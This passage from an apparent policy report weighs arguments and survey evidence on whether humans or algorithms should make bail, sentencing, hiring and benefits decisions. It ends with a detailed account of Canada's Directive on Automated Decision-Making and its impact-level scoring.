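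He may be right about the law, but the argument does not depend on the defendant taking part personally. Her lawyer can still put her case to someone who is supposed to listen, and replacing the judge with a model removes that person.

Judges may not listen well, however. In *Decision Making and Information Integration in the Courts* (1975), Ebbesen and Konecni found that judges who claimed to consider many factors when setting bail relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Dhami and Ayton (2001), in *Bailing and Jailing the Fast and Frugal Way*, found that a rule with only two factors best predicted the decisions of about three quarters of the participants in their experiment. A defendant before such a judge can speak, but what she says probably won't affect the decision. A machine would at least spare her the possible humiliation that Huq described, of having a powerful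 stranger discuss her faults in public, rank her quickly and perhaps simply dislike her.

A defendant might also hope that a judge will show mercy. Huq replied that nobody is entitled to mercy, by definition, so it cannot support a right. This does not seem to follow, because a person can have a claim to ask for mercy without a claim to receive it. But a judge who always follows the prosecutor's recommendation gives the defendant little opportunity to ask.

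The argument for a hearing gets stronger as the stakes rise, but so does the argument for accuracy. Suppose judges wrongly detain 20 of every 100 defendants who would have returned to court, and a model would detain 12. A defendant who prefers the judge must value the hearing more than an eight-point reduction in her risk of jail. Some people might, but the longer the detention, the more they would give up.

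### Reasons and replies

A hearing also lets people learn the reasons for a decision and answer them. Huq pointed out that officials often use coercion without giving reasons, as when a police officer stops someone in the street. He also argued that a machine's decision does have reasons, which its designers supplied when they chose its purpose and data. Those reasons might explain why the system treats people who have missed two court dates as risky, but a defendant would not learn from them whether it mattered that she missed hers because she was in hospital.

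In *What, if Anything, is Wrong About Algorithmic Administration?*, an essay for an Oxford ethics prize, Ryu also argued that machine-learning systems can construct their own features from the data but cannot label them. A court reviewing a sentence might therefore be unable to find out whether one of those features stood for race.

The objection is fair against complex models, but most existing tools are much simpler. A lawyer can recalculate a client's Public Safety Assessment by adding up nine numbers. COMPAS is hard to examine mainly because its owner publishes little about it, and attempts to reconstruct it suggest a fairly simple additive formula. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than older methods is mixed. A legislature that banned secret formulas might therefore lose little accuracy, although the large gains in the New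 York study came from a complex model.

Huq was more sceptical about the value of letting defendants challenge a decision. Defendants with weak cases will appeal too, and a human reviewer cannot reliably tell them from those with strong ones. People with money and education will probably appeal more. Each time a reviewer reverses a correct decision, someone is harmed, perhaps the victim of a crime that detention would have prevented. The law may also make a defendant's explanation irrelevant. If it counts missed court dates whatever the reason, it doesn't matter that the defendant was in hospital. If the reason does matter, Huq would rather add it to the system's data than have people explain themselves one at a time.

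Adding the missing fact to the form would help future defendants more than an appeal would. But the designers first have to learn about it, perhaps only because someone complained, and some facts will always be too unusual for a form. Still, Huq's points show that an appeal can introduce mistakes as well as remove them. If accuracy is the reason for having a right of reply, there has to be evidence that it makes decisions more accurate.

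A defendant's need to answer seems more urgent as the stakes rise, because a false entry that leads to a year in jail does more damage than one that leads to a fine. The comparison of error rates already includes this reason to prevent mistakes, so counting it again as part of the value of procedure would count the same harm twice. The remaining value, that of answering a decision that was correct anyway, does not obviously grow as fast.

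### The individual and the group

A third complaint is that using a model means judging a person by what other people have done. The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, objects to being judged by her zip code or her parents' actions, and says that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. Taken literally, that last claim is wrong. If a patient learns that an operation kills one person in ten, that is relevant to her own choice. Judges generalise too, for instance when they expect a man who has missed three court dates to miss a fourth.

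Huq considered a more careful version, using the example of a laptop whose screen is blue 90% of the time. Someone in another room can reasonably bet that it is blue now. A friend who walks past and sees blue has a different kind of evidence, because she would have seen another colour if the screen had shown one. Evidence about groups is like the bet, in that it can be good enough for prediction but is a poor basis for blaming anyone. If courts punished people for belonging to a group that often steals, members of the group would gain nothing by staying honest, so the punishment would not deter them.

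This version of the argument hardly affects bail, which depends on a prediction. It has more force in sentencing, which is partly a response to what the person did. A judge who adds two years because of a risk score is punishing the offender partly for what similar people have done. *Loomis* forbids this, since a score may not determine the severity of a sentence.

In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) accept that a model may predict accurately but object to how it decides which people are alike. They imagine a mortgage lender whose model assigns the same credit risk to a single mother with gaps in her employment because she could not find affordable childcare, and to an applicant who has suffered no such disadvantage. The model treats the two applicants identically, but Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think their cases differ because an unjust social structure helped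 to cause the mother's risk.

The same could happen with bail. Two defendants might each have a 40% chance of missing court, one because she cannot afford the journey and the other because he plans to leave the state. A thoughtful judge would arrange transport for her and worry about him. Designers could give a model the cause of the risk and more responses to choose from, and Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach do want designers to include information about injustice. But they think only people can judge whether two cases are morally alike, so someone would still have to examine the output.

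Officials are not especially good at treating like cases alike. Just Security's *Process Rights and the Automation of Public Services through AI* says that humans usually fail by treating equals unequally, while machines usually fail by treating unequals equally. In New York, two similar defendants could get different results because they appeared before different judges. A model would apply the same standard to both, even if one of them should have been an exception.

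Applying one standard to everyone can still produce uneven errors. Susienka notes that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Some unevenness of this kind is mathematically unavoidable when groups have different rates of rearrest. Suppose 50 of the 100 defendants in one group would be rearrested, and a tool labels 40 people high-risk, 24 of them correctly. In a second group of 100, 20 would be rearrested, and the tool labels 10 people high-risk, 6 of them correctly. The label is right 60% of the time in both groups. But the tool has wrongly labelled 16 of the 50 people in the first group who would not be rearrested, or 32%, and only 4 of the 80 in the second, or 5%. Equalising these error rates would make the label less reliable for one group than for the other. Huq observed that returning to human judges does not remove the problem and may add more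 errors.

None of these arguments depends much on how much harm an error would do. The demand for individual evidence applies to blame, so a court needs such evidence before imposing even a small fine for theft. A health authority, by contrast, may quarantine a traveller for two weeks because of where she has been, without evidence that she is infected. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach are concerned with injustice, which can affect small decisions as well as large ones.

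### Bearing the weight

Susienka mainly argues that a person loses something even when a machine reaches the right decision. She relies on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, which everyone is owed simply as a moral agent. She thinks a judge who sends someone to prison for life should understand what this will mean for that particular person and take responsibility for it, which she calls bearing the moral weight of the decision. In her view, an AI system cannot do this because it has no self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability. She confines the argument to grave decisions and focuses especially on people such as judges and doctors, whose roles already give them duties towards the person concerned.

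Susienka argues that people who hand such decisions over to AI gradually lose the habit of taking responsibility for their society. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence on someone in front of her may start to wonder whether the law is right. If a model imposed the sentence, fewer people would be prompted to question the law.

A judge who hears a long list of bail cases in one morning is unlikely to feel the weight of each. Susienka could answer that such a judge is failing in her duty, and that the state should give her more time. That would be a good reform, but a legislature that does not intend to pay for it has to compare AI with the hurried judge. Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option, and that people who have suffered biased treatment might reasonably prefer it.

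Susienka's argument may also be compatible with much automation. She objects to an official who merely reports a machine's output. A judge who considers a risk score, adopts its conclusion as her own and explains it to the defendant seems to do what Susienka asks. Susienka doubts that this would last, because officials feel pressure to go along with the system. Judges in criminal courts often override risk scores, which is some evidence against her, although a judge can also override a score without thinking.

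This argument depends more openly on high stakes than any of the others, but it measures them by the importance of the decision, while the cost-of-error rule measures them by the harm a mistake would do. Imposing a life sentence is a grave act even when there is no mistake. A clerk's error in recording an address could lead to a wrongful arrest, yet nobody thinks the clerk must bear a moral weight each time she types one. Susienka's reasoning therefore supports reserving substantive decisions for people, while letting machines do some routine work in which errors could do serious harm. She suggests that the reserved decisions would probably concern liberty, health and relationships, and leaves the exact list to public deliberation. It is not obvious that the list would include decisions about benefits such as Eldridge's.

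### Dr Bentley's Case

Alexander thought that an infallible God could do without procedural rights. Eighteenth-century English judges had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the Bible in *Dr Bentley's Case*, after the University of Cambridge stripped the scholar Richard Bentley of his degrees without hearing him. They pointed out that even God called on Adam before passing judgement. God already knew that Adam had eaten the fruit, so he cannot have been asking in order to find out. Legal writers usually conclude that a hearing has value apart from accuracy because it respects human dignity.

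Ryu instead thinks that God was giving Adam a chance to confess, and that an honest confession brings a person closer to God. By analogy, a fair procedure brings citizens closer to the officials who hold power over them. When administration works well, officials and citizens work out policies and settle disputes together. People give their phones instructions and get information from them, but they don't do things *with* their phones in this sense. Ryu concludes that a machine that decides by itself is procedurally unjust, because nobody can share an activity with it.

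Ryu contrasts this with a procedure that is indifferent to reasons, like the bureaucracy in Kafka's novels. But a model that releases people who are likely to return to court responds to at least some reasons, and a judge who copies the prosecutor's recommendation responds to fewer than she should. Ryu must therefore also claim that responding to reasons is not enough unless someone does it jointly with the person affected.

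Such closeness is unlikely at a bail hearing, because the prosecutor and the defendant want different things. A lawyer would normally advise the defendant not to confess, since the state might use the confession to convict her. Unlike God in Ryu's account, the court doesn't offer absolution in return. The analogy works better at sentencing, when a guilty person can tell the judge what she did and the judge may consider her remorse, though a busy court might give her only a minute or two to speak.

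Cooperation between citizens and officials also seems easiest when little is at stake. Neighbours and a planning officer can work out together where a bus stop should go. The more severe the possible punishment, the more reason the person facing it has to treat the official as an opponent. If Ryu is right about why procedure matters, people should perhaps be most reluctant to automate friendly, local decisions. That would not support a rule that lets machines decide whenever an error would do little harm.

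### Huq's alternative and the power of officials

Huq considered four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: accuracy, the interests of the person affected, the state's duty to act on reasons and treat people individually, and the effects on society beyond the case. One such effect is that human decisions slow the state down, because officials' time is limited. If bail decisions cost almost nothing, for example, a city might find it easier to prosecute people for trivial offences. Human judges can also develop the law as they meet new situations, and automation may increase the power of organisations that already have a lot of data.

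Huq took these concerns seriously but thought an individual right was a poor response, because scattered people, each deciding whether to insist on a human, are unlikely to restrain a powerful institution. This is a good objection to a right to contest or opt out, but a weaker one to the cost-of-error rule, which would exclude machines whether or not anyone complained. A legislature could adopt such an exclusion as a check on the state, much as it might limit the number of prison places. It would then need evidence that slowing the state down does more good than harm, which might not be true for people waiting in jail for a hearing.

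Huq tentatively proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision in place of a right to a human decision. In statistics, a model is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the people it rates at a 10% risk of reoffending go on to reoffend. Huq also meant that the system should not rely on flawed data, should meet the usual industry standards, and should respect due process, privacy and equality. He left most of the details for later work. Even the statistical part would be hard to enforce at present because, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, very few validation studies of criminal risk tools measure calibration.

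The proposal has a limit, because Huq also thought that machines should not make decisions with an ethical component. That seems to rule out fully automated sentencing, since someone has to decide how much punishment an offender deserves. Bail has an ethical component too, because someone has to decide how high a risk justifies jail. But a legislature can settle that question once for everybody, for instance by setting a threshold of 50%, and leave a model to estimate the risk in each case. Just Security suggests something similar for allocating public resources, with people choosing the principle and machines applying it.

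In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, Coglianese endorsed Huq's conclusions. As in his work with Lai, he compared machines with existing bureaucracies, which may treat people coldly or keep them waiting for years. He expects that some people will eventually demand a right to a machine's decision. One of his examples is eBay, whose automated dispute system apparently works so well that customers who have used it are more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. But both sides in an eBay dispute chose to use the site, and they usually have only the price of a purchase at stake. Defendants choose neither the court nor the charge, so eBay is weak evidence that they would want a machine to decide. The point about delay is stronger, since detained defendants wait in jail for a judge.

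*In Defense of Algorithmic Governance* (Lovett, 2025) goes further and argues that algorithms free people from domination by the officials who handle their cases. On this view, depending on an official's will is itself the problem, even if the official is kind. The New York study suggests that such dependence exists in practice, since a defendant's liberty there depended partly on which judge she got. A model that applies one rule to everyone removes that kind of dependence.

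Someone still has to choose the rule, and the people who build or buy a system may be harder to identify and argue with than a judge. A secret formula from a private company could replace one kind of domination with another. Lovett's argument is more convincing for a public rule that elected representatives have approved and anyone can check. Under those conditions, it also directly challenges the cost-of-error rule. An official's power over someone is most dangerous when she can send that person to prison, so people would gain most from being free of that power in the gravest decisions.

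## Experiments on how people judge decisions by machines

People tend to rate a procedure as fairer if they can speak before the decision, even when their words have little influence on it. Chen and colleagues asked whether this holds when the listener is a machine. They measured *perceived procedural justice*, or how fair a procedure seems, whether or not it is fair. Such perceptions bear on the cost-of-error rule in two ways, through whether people value a procedure apart from its effect on accuracy, so that V is above zero for them, and whether they value it more as the stakes rise.

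### Rating the fairness of a machine

In September 2020 the researchers recruited 1,710 Americans, with quotas to match the population, and gave each of them a short story about a man called John Smith. In one version he wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera. In another he asked for bail after police found four pounds of marijuana in his car. In a third he was awaiting sentence for manslaughter and faced five to fifteen years. John lost in every version. The stories varied at random in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning. At a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer so that the algorithm could assess his credibility and emotions.

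On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's. A hearing and understandable reasoning each added about 0.3 points. In a second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, the gap was 0.58 points, and each feature again added about 0.3. The two gains together are about as large as the gap, so participants rated an algorithm with a hearing and understandable reasoning about as fair as a judge with neither.

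The hearing helped the human judge at least as much as it helped the machine, so the gap was no smaller when both held hearings. An agency can therefore make up for automation by adding a hearing only if its officials do not already hold one. Officials held no hearing before they stopped Eldridge's benefits, but most criminal courts already hold hearings.

The researchers also tried to find out why people preferred the human. In the second experiment, perceived accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap and perceived thoroughness for 27%. Beliefs about whether the decider understood John accounted for 12%, and about whether he could voice his arguments for only 2%. Many participants may therefore have thought the algorithm less fair because they expected it to make more mistakes, although the stories described both deciders as highly accurate. But these percentages assume that, after controlling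 for trust in legal authorities, nothing else about participants affected both their fairness ratings and their other answers. Nobody can check this assumption, and someone who simply dislikes algorithms might rate them low on both fairness and accuracy. The main weakness of both experiments is that the stories gave no error rates, so participants had to guess them.

In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) reached a different conclusion about accuracy. They recruited 1,598 Americans through MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants read three stories, in which the police predicted violent crime to decide where to send officers, a school predicted which applicants would graduate, and an immigration office predicted where refugees would find work. Each participant read about one of four arrangements and rated its fairness and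 accuracy from 1 to 7.

| Who decides | Average fairness | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An official alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| An official who sees a computer's prediction and always analyses the case too | 5.20 | 5.2 |
| An official who usually relies on the computer's prediction | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| A computer that nobody can override | 4.64 | 4.83 |

Participants did not think the computer significantly less accurate than the official, but they rated it less fair, and controlling for perceived accuracy barely changed the fairness gap. Something other than accuracy seems to have bothered them. By contrast, they preferred the careful combination of official and computer partly because they expected it to be more accurate.

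The differences were small, and all four arrangements scored above the midpoint of the scale. The differences also varied with the type of official. In the school story, a human admissions board scored 5.15 and the computer 4.70, but in the policing story, a human officer scored 4.51 and the computer 4.50. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that police violence had damaged trust in human officers. The study's main weakness is its sample, which was 63% male and did not represent the American population.

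Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested whether giving reasons would help. Their 4,250 participants, matched to the German population by age, gender and education, read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move nearer his sister, a mother applying for a daycare place, and a student applying for a master's degree. Some participants saw only the result. Others also saw one of four explanations: a statement that the authority had followed the applicable regulations, a list of general criteria, an account of how the criteria applied to the case, or an account of what would have had to be different for the result to change.

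Reasons about the particular case made decisions seem fairer, and did so more for the machine than for the official, which largely closed the gap between them. In the robot-court experiments, understandable reasoning had increased perceived fairness about equally for both, but participants there read only that John could follow a flowchart, without seeing how it applied to him. The main weakness of the German experiment is that the researchers wrote the reasons themselves, while a complex model might not be able to supply true ones.

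### Choosing who decides

Someone who thinks a judge is fairer might still prefer an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, put this choice to 9,030 American adults in a conjoint experiment. In such experiments, people choose between two options that differ at random in several ways, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. The options here were deciders who either handled bail or approved bank loans. For bail, participants saw how often defendants committed a crime after a mistaken release, and how often the decider wrongly jailed low-risk white and minority defendants. About a third of the participants always chose between a human and an algorithm.

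The humans and algorithms had the same error rates on average, but participants chose the judge 7.6 percentage points more often than the algorithm, and the bank manager 4.3 points more often. In the bail version, participants were as likely to choose the algorithm as an otherwise identical judge once the crime rate under the algorithm was eight percentage points lower.

Participants disagreed more than the averages suggest. About a third of those choosing between a judge and an algorithm believed that real algorithms were both fairer and better at keeping crime down, and they chose the algorithm 56% of the time. Another 40% or so believed this of real judges, and chose the judge 63% of the time. These beliefs seem to have influenced participants' choices even though they were shown the error rates. The preference for judges may therefore reflect some doubt about the stated figures, as well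 as any value people place on a human decision for its own sake. The main weakness for this report's question is that Bansak and Paulson did not vary the procedure, so a participant who chose the judge might have been imagining a hearing or just a person.

The law professors Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch found less attachment to human decision-makers. *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, their article for Brookings, summarises a survey of about 4,000 people. Each participant read about a decision on a coffee-shop gift card, a bank loan, a place in a clinical trial or a traffic fine. They were randomly assigned a human or an algorithm to make the decision, and could switch to the other. The researchers varied what participants were told about price, accuracy, speed and the use of private data.

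Overall, 52.2% of participants chose the algorithm over the human. Price mattered most, with 61% choosing the algorithm when it was cheaper or offered a larger benefit, compared with 43% when the terms were equal. When one decider made far fewer errors than the other, 74% chose the more accurate one. Participants split almost evenly when the two were equally accurate, but 65% chose the human when they knew nothing about accuracy.

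Many people kept the decision-maker they started with, including 62% of those who had an algorithm and 58% of those who had a human. This suggests that many of them did not care much either way. The study's main weakness is that the decisions were fairly mundane and, as in the bail and loan study, nobody chose between procedures.

### Job seekers and the value of an appeal

A better test varies procedure and error rates separately. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) did this with 1,919 American job seekers recruited through the survey platform Prolific. Each participant chose eight times between two systems that might evaluate them. The systems wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. They also differed in who decided and in whether they offered an explanation, a human evaluation from the start, a human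 review after rejection, or an independent audit for bias.

| Change to the system | Increase in the share choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Human evaluation available from the start | 12.9 |
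| Explanation of the decision | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Participants valued the appeal about the same at every error rate. The change was within three percentage points, and Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to treat a change of less than five as negligible. If participants valued an appeal only because it corrects mistakes, they should have valued it more when the system made more mistakes. For example, if reviewers reverse half of all wrongful rejections, they rescue 5 of every 100 qualified applicants when the system wrongly rejects 10% of them, and 15 when it wrongly rejects 30%.

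A rough calculation shows that this fits poorly with the idea that people care only about correcting errors. Each percentage point cut from the error rate raised the share of choices by about 1.4 points. If participants had expected reviewers to reverse half the mistakes, the value of the appeal should have risen by about 14 points as the error rate rose from 10% to 30%. A rise of no more than three points would mean they expected reviewers to reverse only about one mistake in ten. An appeal that reversed so few mistakes would be worth about three points, but participants valued the appeal at 15.6.

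Participants also preferred to have a human decide when the two systems had the same error rate, although someone who cared only about wrongful rejections would have no preference. The preference did not increase with the error rate, since it was 28.5 points when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants and 23.9 points when it wrongly rejected 30%.

Another possible explanation is that participants assumed a system with many errors would also have poor appeals, so the two effects cancelled out. They may also have counted the useful-looking features in each column of the table without thinking about what an appeal does. Wang and colleagues presented every safeguard as having no drawbacks, whereas a real appeal takes time and may fail. An earlier study they cite, by Nussberger and colleagues (2022), gives somewhat more support to the instrumental view. Its participants wanted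 AI decisions to be understandable at every level of accuracy, but thought understandability less important as accuracy rose.

Even so, this is the best evidence here that V is above zero for many people. Participants valued having a human decide about as much as a fall of 19 percentage points in the error rate, which would put V at roughly 19% of C. In the earlier example, where officials erred in 10% of cases and the machine in 4%, the rule required V to rise by more than 6% of any increase in C. But Wang and colleagues warn against treating their estimates as exchange rates. The main weakness of these estimates for the cost-of-error rule is that the researchers never varied the stakes. They asked only about job applications, so they could not find out whether V stays at 19% of C when C is much larger.

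### Whether higher stakes matter

The evidence on the effect of stakes is weak. In the first robot-court experiment, the gap between human and machine was 0.35 points for the camera refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the manslaughter sentence. The rule's defenders would expect this order, but the differences could easily be due to chance. The experiment was also too small to rule out a substantial effect. Within its margin of error, the gap for sentencing could be anywhere from about 0.65 points wider than the gap for refunds to 0.25 points narrower. Chen and colleagues correctly reported finding no evidence of a widening gap, but this is not strong evidence that the gap stays the same.

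Bambauer and Risch concluded that people want a human decision-maker more as the stakes rise, because 56.4% chose the algorithm for the gift card and 56% chose the human for the traffic fine. But 58.4% chose the algorithm for the bank loan, even though being refused a loan can matter more than a fine of a few hundred dollars. The fine also differs from the other decisions because the state is accusing the driver of breaking the law. People may want a human when they have an accusation to answer, even a minor one, which would fit the previous section's argument that individual judgement matters most where someone is being blamed.

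Other results are mixed. Bansak and Paulson found that people preferred human decision-makers more strongly for bail than for lending, but bail, unlike lending, also involves a public court and a suspected crime. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a study by Araujo and colleagues (2020) in which people judged automated decisions fairer than human ones when the consequences were severe.

None of these experiments changed the stakes while keeping everything else the same. A refund and a prison sentence differ in the harm a mistake would do, but also in the kind of judgement they require and who decides. Researchers could describe the same bail hearing to everyone and vary only whether the defendant might spend a week or a year in jail.

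### Why the results seem to conflict

The results disagree partly because the questions differ. A rating measures how fair each procedure seems, while a forced choice shows only which one a person prefers, however slightly. If everyone thought a judge was a tenth of a point fairer than a machine, the average ratings would be almost equal, but everyone might choose the judge. A fairness gap of half a point therefore can't be compared directly with a preference of 27 percentage points.

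People also choose for reasons other than fairness, as they did when the algorithm in the Brookings survey was cheaper. On average, the job seekers rated their intention to apply to employers that use AI at 3.24 out of 5, but their belief that such hiring is legitimate at only 2.85, so an employer with plenty of applicants can't conclude that they accept its methods.

Information about accuracy explains some of the remaining preference for human decision-makers. The clearest evidence is the Brookings survey, in which 65% of participants chose the human when they had to guess the error rates, but only about half did when they read that the rates were equal. Participants in the robot-court experiments also had to guess, so some of their apparent concern for fair procedure was probably a belief that machines make more mistakes. That belief cannot explain the whole preference, since the job seekers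 knew the error rates and still strongly preferred a human.

It is harder to explain why the job seekers' preference was so much stronger than that of Bansak and Paulson's participants, who also knew the error rates. One difference is that the job seekers were choosing how someone would judge them, while the others were mostly judging a system for other people. Another is that the human in the hiring experiment always worked with AI, whereas Bansak and Paulson compared a human alone with an algorithm alone. Participants in the policing, school and refugee stories rated the careful combination 0.56 points above the computer, and an official alone only 0.25 points above it. Many people may want a machine to analyse the case and a person to make the final decision.

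### What the experiments can settle

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a government could make an unfair procedure seem fair by holding long hearings before a machine that never changed its decisions, or by giving people false but soothing explanations, and participants might well approve. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants rated an official who usually relied on the computer about as highly as one who did all the work, although the first often did not examine the case at all. Legislators who relied on such ratings could satisfy the public by putting an official's name on the machine's decisions.

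Conversely, people might distrust a fair system because it is unfamiliar, and change their minds after using it for a few years. Either way, the experiments do not answer the moral question of whether institutions owe anyone a hearing.

These experiments are more useful for testing the claim that people feel wronged by accurate machines. The hiring experiment offers some support, since many applicants wanted a human even when the error rates were the same. But nobody in them lost a job or went to jail, and choosing a system in a survey is very different from feeling wronged by one. Researchers would need to ask people after a machine had correctly refused them something they wanted.

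Perceived fairness also matters to someone who judges procedures by their results. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair. If automation made people less willing to obey court orders, the resulting harm would count against automation even if every decision were correct. The experiments did not measure whether people obeyed, so the size of this effect is unknown for decisions by machines.

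Public distrust can also prevent a system from being adopted. In 2020 Californians voted against replacing cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments, after a campaign costing roughly $10 million that portrayed the tools as discriminatory. Yet Bansak and Paulson's participants gave racial disparity little weight when they had to trade it against other errors. They valued closing a 20-point racial gap in wrongful detention about as much as reducing wrongful detention by three points for both groups. Such choices might therefore be a poor guide to how people would vote in a referendum.

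A sizeable minority of participants trust algorithms more than judges, and this disagreement is another reason to favour a right to opt out over the cost-of-error rule. The job seekers valued an opt-out even in systems that rarely made mistakes, although they did not have to wait longer or pay more to use it.

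## Canada's directive: grading government decisions by impact

Canada's federal government has adopted something close to the cost-of-error rule as official policy. A department that builds a system to make or assist decisions about people must first grade the likely impact of those decisions. If the grade is high enough, a human has to make the final decision. These rules are in the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets administrative policy for other departments, launched the directive in 2019 and most recently amended it in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

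The directive applies to simple rule-based programs as well as AI, and to systems that only advise an officer. But only about 97 institutions have to follow it, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive exempts the Canada Revenue Agency, as well as systems that departments built or bought before April 2020 and have not changed significantly since.

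### Four levels of impact

Officials place each system at one of four levels.

| Level | Share of the maximum score | Likely impact | Typical duration | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none | Reversible and brief | System or human |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | System or human |
| III | 51–75% | High | Hard to reverse and ongoing | Human |
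| IV | 76–100% | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | Human |

Impact here means the effect on people's rights, equality, dignity, privacy, autonomy, health and economic interests, and on ecosystems. Both the April 2023 version of the directive and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the later amendments, require a human at Levels III and IV. Under the draft, people must also be able to override a system at Levels I and II, and must check its recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness at Levels III and IV.

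Canada's directive is looser than the cost-of-error rule because it lets a system decide alone even when the impact is moderate. At Levels III and IV, the system may still recommend a decision, so the person affected depends on an official who is willing to reject its recommendation.

The levels also measure the impact of a decision, which is different from the harm done by a wrong one. Permanent residence changes someone's life whether or not the official was right to grant it. On this point the directive is closer to Susienka, who would reserve grave decisions for humans even if there were no mistakes.

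### How officials calculate the level

The level comes from a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about the steps a department has taken to manage that risk. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives the maximum score for each group of risk questions.

| Subject of the questions | Maximum points | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| The project and the reasons for it | 22 | 13% |
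| The system | 17 | 10% |
| The algorithm | 15 | 9% |
| The type of decision | 8 | 5% |
| The impact on people and ecosystems | 52 | 31% |
| The data | 55 | 33% |
| Total | 169 | 100% |

The questions about impact include how long the effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. But they carry slightly fewer points than the questions about data, so the level measures the riskiness of the whole project. Two extreme examples, which real projects are unlikely to match, show how much the other answers matter. A system with the highest possible scores for impact and type of decision, and zero for everything else, would have 60 points, or 36%. That is Level II, which doesn't require a human to make the final decision. A system with no impact on anyone and the highest scores for everything else would have 117 points, or 69%, and a human would have to make the final decision.

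Asking about data makes sense because poor data make mistakes more likely. But Posner multiplied the probability of a mistake by its harm, so a harmless mistake has an expected cost of zero however bad the data are. The questionnaire instead adds the two kinds of risk, so data quality can push a harmless system up a level or keep a dangerous one at a lower level.

A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points may deduct 15% from its risk score. A project with 95 risk points, or 56% of the maximum, would normally be at Level III. The deduction lowers its score to about 81 points, or 48%, which puts it at Level II. Good safeguards can therefore remove the requirement for a human decision-maker. This may be sensible if the safeguards prevent mistakes, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks that people are owed a human decision even when the safeguards work.

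The Secretariat also tells officials to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know which one is right. This is cautious for mitigation, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it can understate risk. Officials who don't know how long a wrong decision would affect people must answer as if the effect were brief. Rudner's argument that people should demand stronger evidence where a mistake would be more serious suggests that officials should instead assume the most serious effect until they know more.

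### A visitor visa

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses a system of this kind for visitor visas. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) explains that the system picks out straightforward applications, such as those from certain people who were approved to visit Canada in the past ten years. It sorts the rest by complexity and assigns them to officers. According to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, the system automatically approves routine applicants' eligibility. An officer then checks whether the applicant is admissible and makes the final decision.

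IRCC published its assessment of the visa system in January 2022 and graded the system at Level II, according to *Q-1772* (2023), its reply to a parliamentary question. Another of the department's published assessments shows how a project's scores determine its level. IRCC (2023) gave an immigration tool 52 points for risk and 35 for mitigation. On the current scale, the 35 points are 45% of the maximum for mitigation, which is too low for a deduction from the risk score. The 52 points are 31% of the maximum for risk, which is within Level II.

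Under the 2023 version of the directive, a department with a Level II system has to:

- tell applicants in plain language that automation is involved;
- have at least one qualified expert review the system, and publish the review or a summary;
- analyse how the system might affect people according to their gender and other characteristics;
- give anyone it refuses a meaningful explanation, including the main factors behind the decision;
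- write documentation so that staff understand the system.

A project at Level I has fewer duties. Officials gave a tool for managing the workload in the employment insurance programme a score of 30 points, which placed it at Level I, so the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* list no duty to arrange a peer review, analyse the effects on different groups or notify claimants.

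Level II does not prohibit IRCC from letting its system refuse visas. The department decided against this, and IRCC (2022) said that only an officer can refuse an application and that the system never recommends refusal. An applicant therefore has a human decision-maker because of the department's own policy, not because Level II requires one.

The department has automated more of the process for some other travellers. Its system for electronic travel authorisations, which some visitors need instead of a visa, can approve an applicant's eligibility and admissibility and give final approval. IRCC did not have to assess this system because it is older than the assessment requirement.

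The duty to explain refusals may also be weaker than it looks. In its 2023 assessment, IRCC reserved the right to keep the tool's rules from the public to protect the immigration system. This is understandable, since applicants could adjust their answers to fit a published rule. But a refused applicant who learns the main factors in her case may still be unable to tell whether the rule behind them was sensible.

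### Who checks the score

Departments grade their own systems. Under the 2023 text, the senior official in charge of a programme is normally also responsible for assessing the system it will use. That official probably wants the project to go ahead, and a lower level means less work and fewer approvals. A Level III system needs approval from the department's top civil servant, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

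Peer review is the main check on her answers. For example, a data science team at the foreign ministry reviewed one of the immigration department's work permit models. IRCC's *Peer review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* lists validating the impact assessment among the aims. The reviewers came from another department of the same government, which the directive allows at Level II. Levels III and IV require at least two experts, who can also come from federal bodies.

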